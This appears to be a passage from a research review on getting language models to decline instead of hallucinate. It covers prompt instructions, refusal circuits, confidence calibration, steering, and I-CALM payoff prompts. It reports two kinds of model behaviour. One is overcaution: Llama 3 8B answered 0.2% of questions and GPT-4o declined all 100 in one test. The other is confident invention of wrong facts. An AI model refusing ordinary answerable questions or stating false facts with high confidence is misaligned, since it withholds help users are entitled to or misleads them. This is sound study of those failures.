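| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wrong answers, 50 questions | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Declined, 100 questions without text | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | Declined, 100 questions without text | 0% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
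| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Declined, 100 questions without text | 0% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

The gate did worst when the text contained two contradictory answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually picked one and repeated it, so their answers scored high for agreement and for words found in the text. The gate let through 70% of these answers, while the instruction stopped all of them.

The results for the 50 questions hardly support Hintsanen's conclusion that nearly eliminating hallucinations required both the instruction and the gate. The instruction alone eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and adding the gate prevented one more wrong answer out of 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gate was more useful in the second test, where GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored the instruction on 38 questions. Weaker models follow such instructions less reliably.

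The instruction led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to decline one of the ten questions whose answer was in the text, while the gate blocked none of the ten. With so few questions, a single refusal is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Hintsanen tested only one wording of the instruction and only OpenAI models. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, compared with one for an instruction.

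The second test comes closest to a closed-book product, but Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because no text supported it. GPT-4o declined all 100 questions under the instruction, though it could probably have answered many of them correctly without any text. Its perfect score shows that it followed an instruction to require evidence. A developer who used the same prompt in a product without documents might get no answers at all.

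### When the documents leave out the answer

Many products give the model documents to answer from, and users then ask about something the documents don't cover. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested GPT-4o in this situation with 331 questions on Singapore's immigration rules, pensions, health insurance and road rules. They turned official information into a list of separate facts, each with a question. Before asking each question, they removed only the fact that answered it, so the correct response was to decline.

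A basic prompt told GPT-4o to cite the fact it had used, or to say "no citation". A conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the supplied facts and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain a clear answer. Another model judged whether GPT-4o had declined and, if not, whether its answer was at least partly correct. The percentages that Foo and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of questions:

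| Facts supplied | Prompt | At least partly right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 78 | 247 | 6 |
| All the remaining facts | Basic | 64 | 179 | 88 |
| All the remaining facts | Conservative | 42 | 126 | 163 |
| Five most similar to the question | Basic | 59 | 139 | 133 |
| Five most similar to the question | Conservative | 43 | 87 | 201 |
| Five most similar to guessed answers | Basic | 46 | 156 | 129 |
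| Five most similar to guessed answers | Conservative | 36 | 96 | 199 |

Without any documents, GPT-4o declined only six questions and got three quarters of the questions wrong. The basic prompt told it to note a missing citation but not to withhold an unsupported answer. Under the same prompt, it declined far more often when given facts that didn't answer the question, perhaps because it could then see that the relevant fact was missing, whereas without documents it had nothing to search.

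The conservative prompt reduced wrong answers by 30–38%, depending on which facts GPT-4o received. GPT-4o still answered 39–51% of the questions, despite the instruction not to use outside knowledge. With a third prompt, which presented the facts as somebody's opinions, it declined about as often as with the basic prompt.

The conservative prompt made the remaining answers only slightly more reliable. Across the three ways of supplying facts, it removed 165 wrong answers and 48 that were at least partly right, and the false-answer rate fell from 74% to 72%. GPT-4o withheld right and wrong answers in nearly the same proportion as it had been giving them, much as if it had declined at random. This is less surprising given that the prompt told GPT-4o to check whether the documents contained the answer, and gave it no reason to keep the answers it was more likely to know.

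## What a model can report about its own ignorance

GPT-4o may have withheld right and wrong answers in similar proportions because it could not tell them apart, or because it could but the prompt did not lead it to do so. An instruction to decline when unsure works only if the model detects that it lacks the answer and that detection changes what it writes. In the ladder problem, for instance, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing but still picked an option.

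### A familiar name with a missing fact

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced both steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by asking about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, the model completed it with "pickleball". When they asked in a normal conversation which sport he plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him.

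To explain the difference, the researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a first name. They then traced which features pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. One group, which they called "can't answer" features, seems to switch on in any conversation. A second group, for unfamiliar names, seems to switch on whenever a name appears, and it strengthens the first. The model therefore declines by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

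The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies like "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer for Karpathy too.

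The features that overrode the refusal thus seem to have responded to the person rather than to the particular fact in question. DeepSeek-V3 could have invented birthdays for Kalai for a similar reason, since his name appears on many papers. But the Anthropic researchers studied only their own model, on a few chosen prompts. They often had to change the features far beyond normal levels, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

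Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found related patterns for known and unknown athletes and films in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features. The autoencoders were trained only on a base model, but changing the patterns they revealed also changed whether the chat version declined to answer. The researchers suggest that chat training reused a mechanism for recognising names that already existed after pretraining. Such a mechanism would help a model decline questions about people it does not recognise, but it is a poor guide to whether the model learned a particular date about someone it does.

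### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or declines. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing a necessary document.

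Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" and "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

where each *z* is the highest logit in its group. If the margin is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

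The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

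To find the components responsible, the researchers used a method called causal gating:

1. They attached an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), to each attention head and each MLP layer, the two kinds of component that do most of the work in these models. They left the weights unchanged.
2. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
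3. They continued the training in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and one with added pressure to close them.
4. If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, they labelled its component commitment-promoting. If it stayed closed despite the pressure to open, they labelled the component abstention-promoting. The other gates followed the pressure, so their components mattered little.

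The labelled components made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. Components that promoted commitment tended to sit in earlier layers. Even when a model correctly declined to answer, its internal state moved towards answering for the first 80% of the layers and turned back only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer without support because the correction comes late and is too weak.

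The labels describe how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component does not necessarily always push in the direction its label suggests. Switching off the abstention-promoting components mostly turned refusals into answers, as expected, but switching off the commitment-promoting components had the same effect, and more strongly. Switching off the commitment-promoting components also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, lowering the AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components therefore seem to help the model recognise an answerable question as well as push it to answer.

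Nguyen and colleagues also made each group up to three times as strong. Separately, they trained a small classifier to determine from the components' contributions whether the model should answer.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger commitment-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
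| Decision made by the classifier | about 25% | 12.7% |

(The 25% is a calculation from the classifier's overall accuracy, assuming that half of the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply.)

Strengthening either group reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as a blunt instruction to be cautious might. The classifier reduced both, raising the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. It also improved on the models' own decisions on two other question sets and in two larger models. The components together therefore contained information that the models did not fully use. But most of the classifier's gain came from answering questions the models had needlessly declined, and it still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

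Like most of AbstentionBench, these benchmarks do not test models on facts they never learned. Nguyen and colleagues say their study does not address wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Declining when confidence is low

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step on questions that did have answers. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen first had to pick one, and the researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt advising that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

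If a model acts on its confidence, low confidence in the first round should predict abstention in the second. The researchers fitted the model

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's confidence in its first answer, *D* measures the question's difficulty, and the *β*s are estimated from the data. A negative *β<sub>C</sub>* means that the model abstains less as its confidence rises. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the alternatives they tested, such as the topic and wording of the question, with effects roughly ten times as large.

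To test whether confidence affected how often Gemma abstained, the researchers steered its internal activations towards patterns typical of high or low confidence. They had extracted both patterns from questions that Gemma answered correctly, so the patterns did not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. Gemma abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

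These models could therefore act on a signal of confidence without further training. But not every model responds this way to such a prompt. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Multiple choice also makes ignorance easier to detect, because a model that can compare four candidates has more information than one that must produce an answer itself. For the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, for example, the options included the right name and "Golden Gate".

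### How to check a stated probability

Developers often cannot see a model's internal signals, so they ask it to state how likely it is to be right. This verbal confidence is useful to them only if it is well calibrated, matching how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
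|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 35 points |

Only the first row is well calibrated. The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by each row's share of the answers, which gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 35 = 23.5 points. The model is overconfident, and its answers at 95% confidence are no more reliable than those at 80%.

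To decide which answers to withhold, a developer needs right answers to tend to get higher confidence numbers than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Good calibration does not guarantee that pattern. This model is right 58% of the time, so if it stated 58% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but a developer could not use the number to filter answers.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was an early and influential study of this subject. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) cites it for the finding that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Users cannot see these probabilities in many commercial models, so researchers such as Xiong and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence in words or numbers. They found that these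 statements were calibrated differently from the underlying probabilities.

### High confidence in wrong answers

Language models often report far too much confidence in their answers to hard factual questions. Kim and colleagues asked models for both an answer and a confidence level on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and models from several families consistently reported high confidence in wrong answers. When a model answered that it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little to the answer.

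*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of Korean factual questions, reports calibration errors of 61.5 points for HCX SEED-14B and 64.1 for Kanana 1.5-8B, both specialised in Korean, and 71.4 for Llama 3.1-70B. Models that answered more questions correctly were better calibrated, but they may not be better at recognising their mistakes. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is 95 minus its accuracy, so learning more facts is enough to reduce the error.

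*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. Stated confidence was more informative in *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), which tested knowledge of software development. Every model was overconfident, but answers with higher stated confidence were more often right.

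Calibration looks better still when averaged over easier or mixed tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% across several sets of questions, while their accuracy was 79%. The models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. On one task, they were even underconfident when answers could be off by up to 20 years, stating 80.5% confidence in answers that had a 92.0% chance of being right. The gap on obscure facts can therefore be much larger than the nine-point average.

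*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports the corresponding chance of being right. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

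In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in the other, where the evidence was buried. The study tested models as agents, which is a different task from recalling facts, but it shows that some of the strongest recent models are still overconfident.

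### How a model arrives at the number it states

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that a model asked to rate its confidence in an answer did much of the assessment before it reached the point of stating the rating. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA and told the model to give only a rating, with no reasoning. The signal that determined the rating appeared at the line break just after the answer.

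They tested this in several ways:

- Changing the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence changed the rating. The same change one token later did nothing.
- When they copied the activations at the line break from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- When they stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer as it stated its confidence, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. Blocking access to the line break changed it about twice as often.

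Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores an assessment of its answer and retrieves it when asked. The assessment reflected more than the probability the model assigned to its own words. Six measures of that probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

This counts against the idea that a model's stated confidence has no basis in its internal state. However, a richer assessment is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly lower than the 0.75 the researchers got from the average probability of the answer's words.

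Timing also matters for prompts. A model rating its confidence can assess its finished answer, but a model told to answer only if sure has to decide before it writes one. A developer could avoid this problem by having the model draft an answer and then decide whether to keep it.

The stored assessment can also be inflated when the model states it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause in two models with 3 billion parameters each. They took wrong answers that the model had rated with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and asked for the rating again. In some cases, the rating fell sharply, so the model was more confident in its mistake than in the correct answer. The researchers used these cases to find a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised the rating.

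Replacing the activity of those components with an average value reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 57.0 points to 1.8 on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. This improvement may not reflect an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time and gives every answer 20% confidence has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.160. Llama's Brier score after the change was 0.161. If its accuracy was near 20%, which is plausible for so small a model, it may have begun giving every answer low confidence. A milder adjustment left a calibration error of 6.3 points but a better Brier score of 0.146, so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably remained.

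### Uncertainty that the wording leaves out

A model can also be uncertain in a way that shows only when it answers repeatedly. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared this internal uncertainty with the doubt that models express in their wording. They measured the first by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy of the groups:

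$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would give 1.58 bits, while three identical dates would give zero. A second model rated how much doubt each answer expressed. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" sounds less certain than "Bournemouth".

The two measures often disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure exaggerates the disagreement because Llama declined 43% of those questions. A model that says "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has an entropy of zero, because all its answers mean the same thing. Even so, Ji and colleagues found many wrong answers that sounded certain although the model's sampled answers varied widely.

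They then found a direction in the models' activations that controlled how uncertain the answers sounded. When a model's internal uncertainty was higher than its expressed doubt, they pushed its activations along that direction by an amount that depended on the gap. The results on PopQA were:

| Model | | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 23.5% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
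| | after | 21.0% | 23.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | before | 26.4% | 58.2% | 15.4% |
| | after | 23.9% | 32.5% | 43.6% |

Mistral gave about a third fewer answers after the change. If it had dropped answers at random, its share of questions answered correctly would have fallen by nearly 9 percentage points, but it fell by only 2.5. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 69% to 58%. Mistral expressed doubt about some of the remaining wrong answers, so only 26.7% of all questions still got a confident wrong answer.

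A substantial part of such improvements may have come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama's activations in a random direction, confident wrong answers on PopQA fell from 33.7% to 28.8%, compared with a fall to 21.6% for the chosen direction. The method also needs access to the model's activations, and its more effective form needs several sampled answers per question.

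Prompts may expose some of this hidden uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered SimpleQA questions and rated its confidence in its own answer and in each of ten alternatives. Only one answer can be right, so the ratings should total no more than 100%. The total was higher when GPT-4.1's answer was wrong, which suggests that it accepted suggestions more readily when it was uncertain. Asking only about its own answer would not have revealed this.

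### Is the signal unused or too weak?

These results support two explanations of why a prompt can fail. The model may have a usable signal of its ignorance but not act on it under ordinary prompts. Or the signal may be weak for rare facts, so prompting the model to use it would help little.

If a model has a good signal of what it doesn't know but isn't using it, better wording should lower the share of its answers that are false. If the signal is weak, wording will mainly change how many questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 30 of them correctly, and an instruction then makes it decline half. With no useful signal, it should keep about 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so its false-answer rate will stay at 70%. With a good signal, it might keep 27 right answers and 23 wrong ones, which would reduce the rate to 46%.

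The steering results for Mistral favour the first explanation. The model had enough information to drop answers that were mostly wrong, but did not do so under the ordinary prompt. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained supports the same explanation for unanswerable questions. Kumaran and colleagues show that models can act on their confidence when a prompt gives them a clear option to decline.

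Ji and colleagues also provide some evidence for the second explanation. They measured how well the entropy of a model's answers identified hallucinations, again using AUROC:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

All three models scored lower on the other two sets than on TriviaQA, and Qwen's score on PopQA was barely better than chance. Adding the doubt that the models expressed raised the PopQA scores to between 0.74 and 0.76, partly because the test counted refusals as correct behaviour and refusals sound uncertain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, since Llama and Mistral scored lowest on NQ-Open, whose questions come from ordinary searches. Entropy is also only one way to look for the signal, and it fails whenever a model repeats the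 same mistake.

The strength of the signal probably depends on which knowledge is missing. An unfamiliar name can trigger a refusal before the model attempts an answer, and a well-worded prompt can encourage that refusal. If the model recognizes a person's name but hasn't learned the date in question, the recognition may suppress the refusal, as it seems to have done for Karpathy. Sampling several answers and comparing them might then reveal that the model is guessing, but a system prompt doesn't give the model those answers to compare.

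Researchers could test this directly by asking a model about real people, sorted by how often the training text mentions both the person and the fact in question. They could then compare the best available prompt with a classifier that reads the model's activations. If the classifier did much better on the rarest facts, the activations would contain information that better prompts could use. If both did little better than chance, prompts such as I-CALM, which ask for a confidence rating and state the penalty for a wrong answer, could make the model answer less often but not help it choose which answers to withhold.

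## Asking for confidence and stating the cost of a wrong answer

An instruction to answer only when sure doesn't specify how sure the model must be. A developer can be more exact by stating the reward for a right answer, the penalty for a wrong one, and the payoff for declining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that combines such payoffs with a short list of principles and a request that the model state its confidence.

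The system prompt contains the principles, which include telling the truth, treating all topics with humility and making no assumptions without evidence. The user's message then sets out the scoring, in which the model gains one point for a correct answer, gains 0.4 points for "I don't know" and loses one point for an incorrect answer. The message also includes a request for the model's confidence in any answer, rated from 0 to 1.

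The points exist only in the prompt and don't change the model's weights, so stating them can work only if the model already tends to answer differently when a prompt describes a penalty.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one costs *b*, and declining earns *g*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

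$$pa - (1-p)b \;=\; p(a+b) - b$$

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least *g*, which means

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{g+b}{a+b}$$

With the payoffs in I-CALM, the threshold is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.7. The model should answer if it has at least a 70% chance of being right and otherwise decline.

OpenAI had proposed choosing the threshold *t* first, then stating the matching penalty in the prompt. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. It is also told that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. (For 75% the penalty should be 3, although OpenAI's paper prints 2.) A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

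The two schemes are equivalent for a model that maximises its expected score. If we subtract 0.4 from each of I-CALM's payoffs and divide by 0.6, a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 2.33 points, which is OpenAI's penalty for a target of 70%.

OpenAI notes that some human exams have used similar rules, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, whose instructions stated that wrong answers lost points. Its proposal is mainly about benchmarks. If a benchmark's instructions state the penalty, a single model could adapt and do best under every penalty. Otherwise, whether a model that often abstains does better than one that usually guesses will depend on the penalty.

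OpenAI calls this ability behavioural calibration. A researcher can test for it by varying the target and checking whether the model answers fewer questions, and more reliably, as the target rises. OpenAI did not claim that existing models would pass. Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs widely enough to test for behavioural calibration.

### What GPT-5 mini gained and lost

The main experiment used GPT-5 mini, at its minimal reasoning setting, on the 14,267 questions in PopQA. All of the questions have known answers, so declining is never correct and is useful only if the model would otherwise have been wrong.

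Zong and colleagues used a two-stage test. If the model's first response, which is what a user would see, was "I don't know", the prompt also required a best guess and a confidence rating for it. The guess did not affect the score, but it let the researchers compare what the model would have said with the correct answer.

From the published rates, we can calculate what happened per 100 questions:

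| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 46 | 51 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |

Of the 44 questions that GPT-5 mini declined, its guess was right on about 9 and wrong on about 35. If it had given all of its guesses as answers, it would have got 45 questions right, almost the same as without the prompt. The prompt therefore reduced wrong answers by getting the model to withhold them, with little change in its knowledge.

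However, GPT-5 mini withheld answers selectively. It kept 36 right answers, whereas dropping the same number of answers at random would have kept about 27. Its false-answer rate fell from 52% to 36%, a much better result than with the conservative prompt for GPT-4o on Singapore's regulations, where the rate hardly changed. GPT-5 mini therefore had a usable signal of which answers were doubtful, but did not use it when given only the question.

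Zong and colleagues summarise this selectivity in one number. They take the share of would-be errors that the model withheld, add the share of would-be correct answers that it kept, and subtract 1:

$$J = \frac{\text{errors withheld}}{\text{all errors}} + \frac{\text{correct answers kept}}{\text{all correct answers}} - 1$$

A model that declines at random scores zero on average, however often it declines, and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its correct answers, so it scored 0.44.

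This measure depends on the model making a serious guess after it has declined to answer, which it may not do. When the system prompt contained only the principle against making assumptions without evidence, the false-answer rate was 36.5%, nearly as low as with all five principles. But when guesses were counted, the model got 61.4% of questions wrong, compared with 55.5% with no principles. A sentence in the prompt cannot erase facts from the weights, so the model probably guessed less well, or refused to guess, once it had said "I don't know". It may therefore have been able to answer some of the questions counted as withheld errors.

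GPT-5 mini also answered too often for the payoffs in its prompt. An answer was worth giving only if it had at least a 70% chance of being right, but 64% of the model's answers were right. The model earned about 0.34 points per question, while replying "I don't know" to every question would have earned 0.4. The payoffs are arbitrary, so this does not mean that a model that never answers is better than a useful one.

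### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

To see what each part contributed, Zong and colleagues removed the payoffs, the confidence request and the principles in turn. The counts and points below are again calculations from their rates, with the counts rounded to add up to 100:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selectivity (*J*) | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
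| Without payoffs | 43 | 33 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Without the confidence request | 18 | 7 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Without principles | 40 | 29 | 31 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Every removal made the model worse at choosing which questions to answer. Without the payoffs or the principles, it answered more often and was wrong more often. Without the confidence request, it declined three quarters of the questions, including more than half of those it could have answered correctly. That version still earned the most points because it gave so few wrong answers. The best prompt therefore depends on how much a developer minds losing correct answers.

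Zong and colleagues also tested a plain prompt, with no payoffs, principles or confidence request, that told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, or about 30 of more than 14,000, so an instruction that many developers would consider harmless made it useless as a source of facts.

GPT-5 mini answered at most 30% of the questions when the prompt gave it the option to decline but did not ask for its confidence. It answered more than half when the prompt also asked for confidence. Zong and colleagues conclude that giving a rating makes the model assess itself, which prevents needless abstention. But the response format puts the answer, or "I don't know", before the rating, so the model has already chosen whether to answer by the time it rates its confidence. Alternatively, the confidence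 field may let the model express doubt without declining. It could give an uncertain answer and rate it 0.4 instead of saying "I don't know".

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answer, rate their confidence in the answer, and then choose whether to commit to it or abstain, all as separate steps. According to the title, the rating is more closely related to the model's choice to commit than to whether the answer is right.

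The principles had an effect beyond making the prompt longer. Each one alone lowered GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate from 41.8% to between 36.5% and 39.5%, and all five together lowered it to 35.5%. "Be responsible for your words and their consequences" had the smallest effect. For Llama and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which responded weakly to the payoffs, adding the principles produced the largest improvement.

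### Mentioning "I don't know" a second time

An earlier version of the I-CALM paper includes a test that separates the payoffs from the words used to describe them. Starting from a prompt that announced a one-point penalty for wrong answers and asked for confidence, the researchers added one element at a time:

| Prompt | Declined | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and confidence request, no mention of "I don't know" | 3% | 52% |
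| Also permits "I don't know" | 16% | 48% |
| Also states that "I don't know" earns 0 points | 25% | 44% |
| Raises those 0 points to 0.4 | 32% | 41% |
| Also adds the principles | 45% | 34% |

(These results come from a separate run, so the last row differs slightly from the main one.)

The penalty alone had no effect. When the prompt didn't mention "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 13,829 questions whether or not a wrong answer lost a point. The second and third prompts describe the same payoffs, since declining earns nothing in either case, but GPT-5 mini declined 9% more of the questions when the prompt stated this explicitly. That increase was larger than the one from raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.4. Much of the apparent response to incentives may therefore be a response to reading "I don't know" more often.

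This result did not hold for GPT-4o mini. Permission to decline had a large effect on that model, but the model answered slightly more questions, not fewer, with the added statement that declining earned zero points.

### The model mostly ignored the size of the payoffs

If GPT-5 mini were using the payoffs to decide, its behaviour should follow the threshold. Zong and colleagues ran the full prompt with eight combinations of payoffs, always giving one point for a right answer. The third column is calculated with the formula above:

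| Cost of a wrong answer | Reward for declining | Confidence required | Questions answered | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 66% | 41% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 68% | 41% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 63% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 67% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 56% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 59% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 61% | 38% |

The required confidence rises from 20% to 90%, but the share of questions answered falls only from 66% to 61%. In the lower half of the table, that share is no lower in the last row than in the first. A model that could judge how likely it was to be right and followed the rule in the last row would give false answers at most 10% of the time, but GPT-5 mini gave them 38% of the time.

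For every reward, GPT-5 mini answered fewer questions when a wrong answer lost a point than when it had no penalty. But two of the combinations require the same confidence, 60%, and the model answered 63% of the questions with one and 59% with the other. Its answer rate also differed between the two combinations that require 80%. Mentioning a penalty seems to make the model more cautious, whatever threshold the numbers imply.

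More extreme payoffs make this plainer. Zong and colleagues tried these with the version of the prompt that leaves out the principles:

- With a penalty of 100 points, the model should answer only if it is 99.4% sure. It answered 69% of the questions, as it did with a penalty of 1, and 42.5% of its answers were false. If the points had been real, it would have lost about 29 per question.
- With a reward of 100 points for a right answer, any answer with more than a 1.4% chance of being right is worth giving. GPT-5 mini answered about 75%.
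- With a reward of 40 points for declining, the model should never answer, because even a certain answer earns only 1. It still answered about 43%.

(The last two shares are calculated from the proportions of errors and correct answers that the model withheld.)

GPT-5 mini adjusted in the right direction when the rewards changed, but much less than it should have, and it barely reacted to the penalty. A developer who raises the stated penalty to stop a model from inventing facts may see no improvement.

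Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also had little effect, and the share of questions answered stayed between 51% and 58%. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's behaviour depends on relative payoffs, since the threshold stays the same when every payoff grows by the same factor. But a model whose behaviour depended little on the payoffs would give the same result, and the test with the penalty of 100 makes that explanation more likely.

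Other researchers had already doubted that models respond to such numbers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated the scoring in the system prompt, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer that varied while the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. Zong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models often fail to adjust how much they abstain even when the penalty varies substantially. OpenAI credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with earlier "risk-informing" prompts that stated explicit penalties. Both earlier studies gave nothing for abstaining, whereas I-CALM rewards it, and that reward seems to have affected GPT-5 mini more than the other payoffs did.

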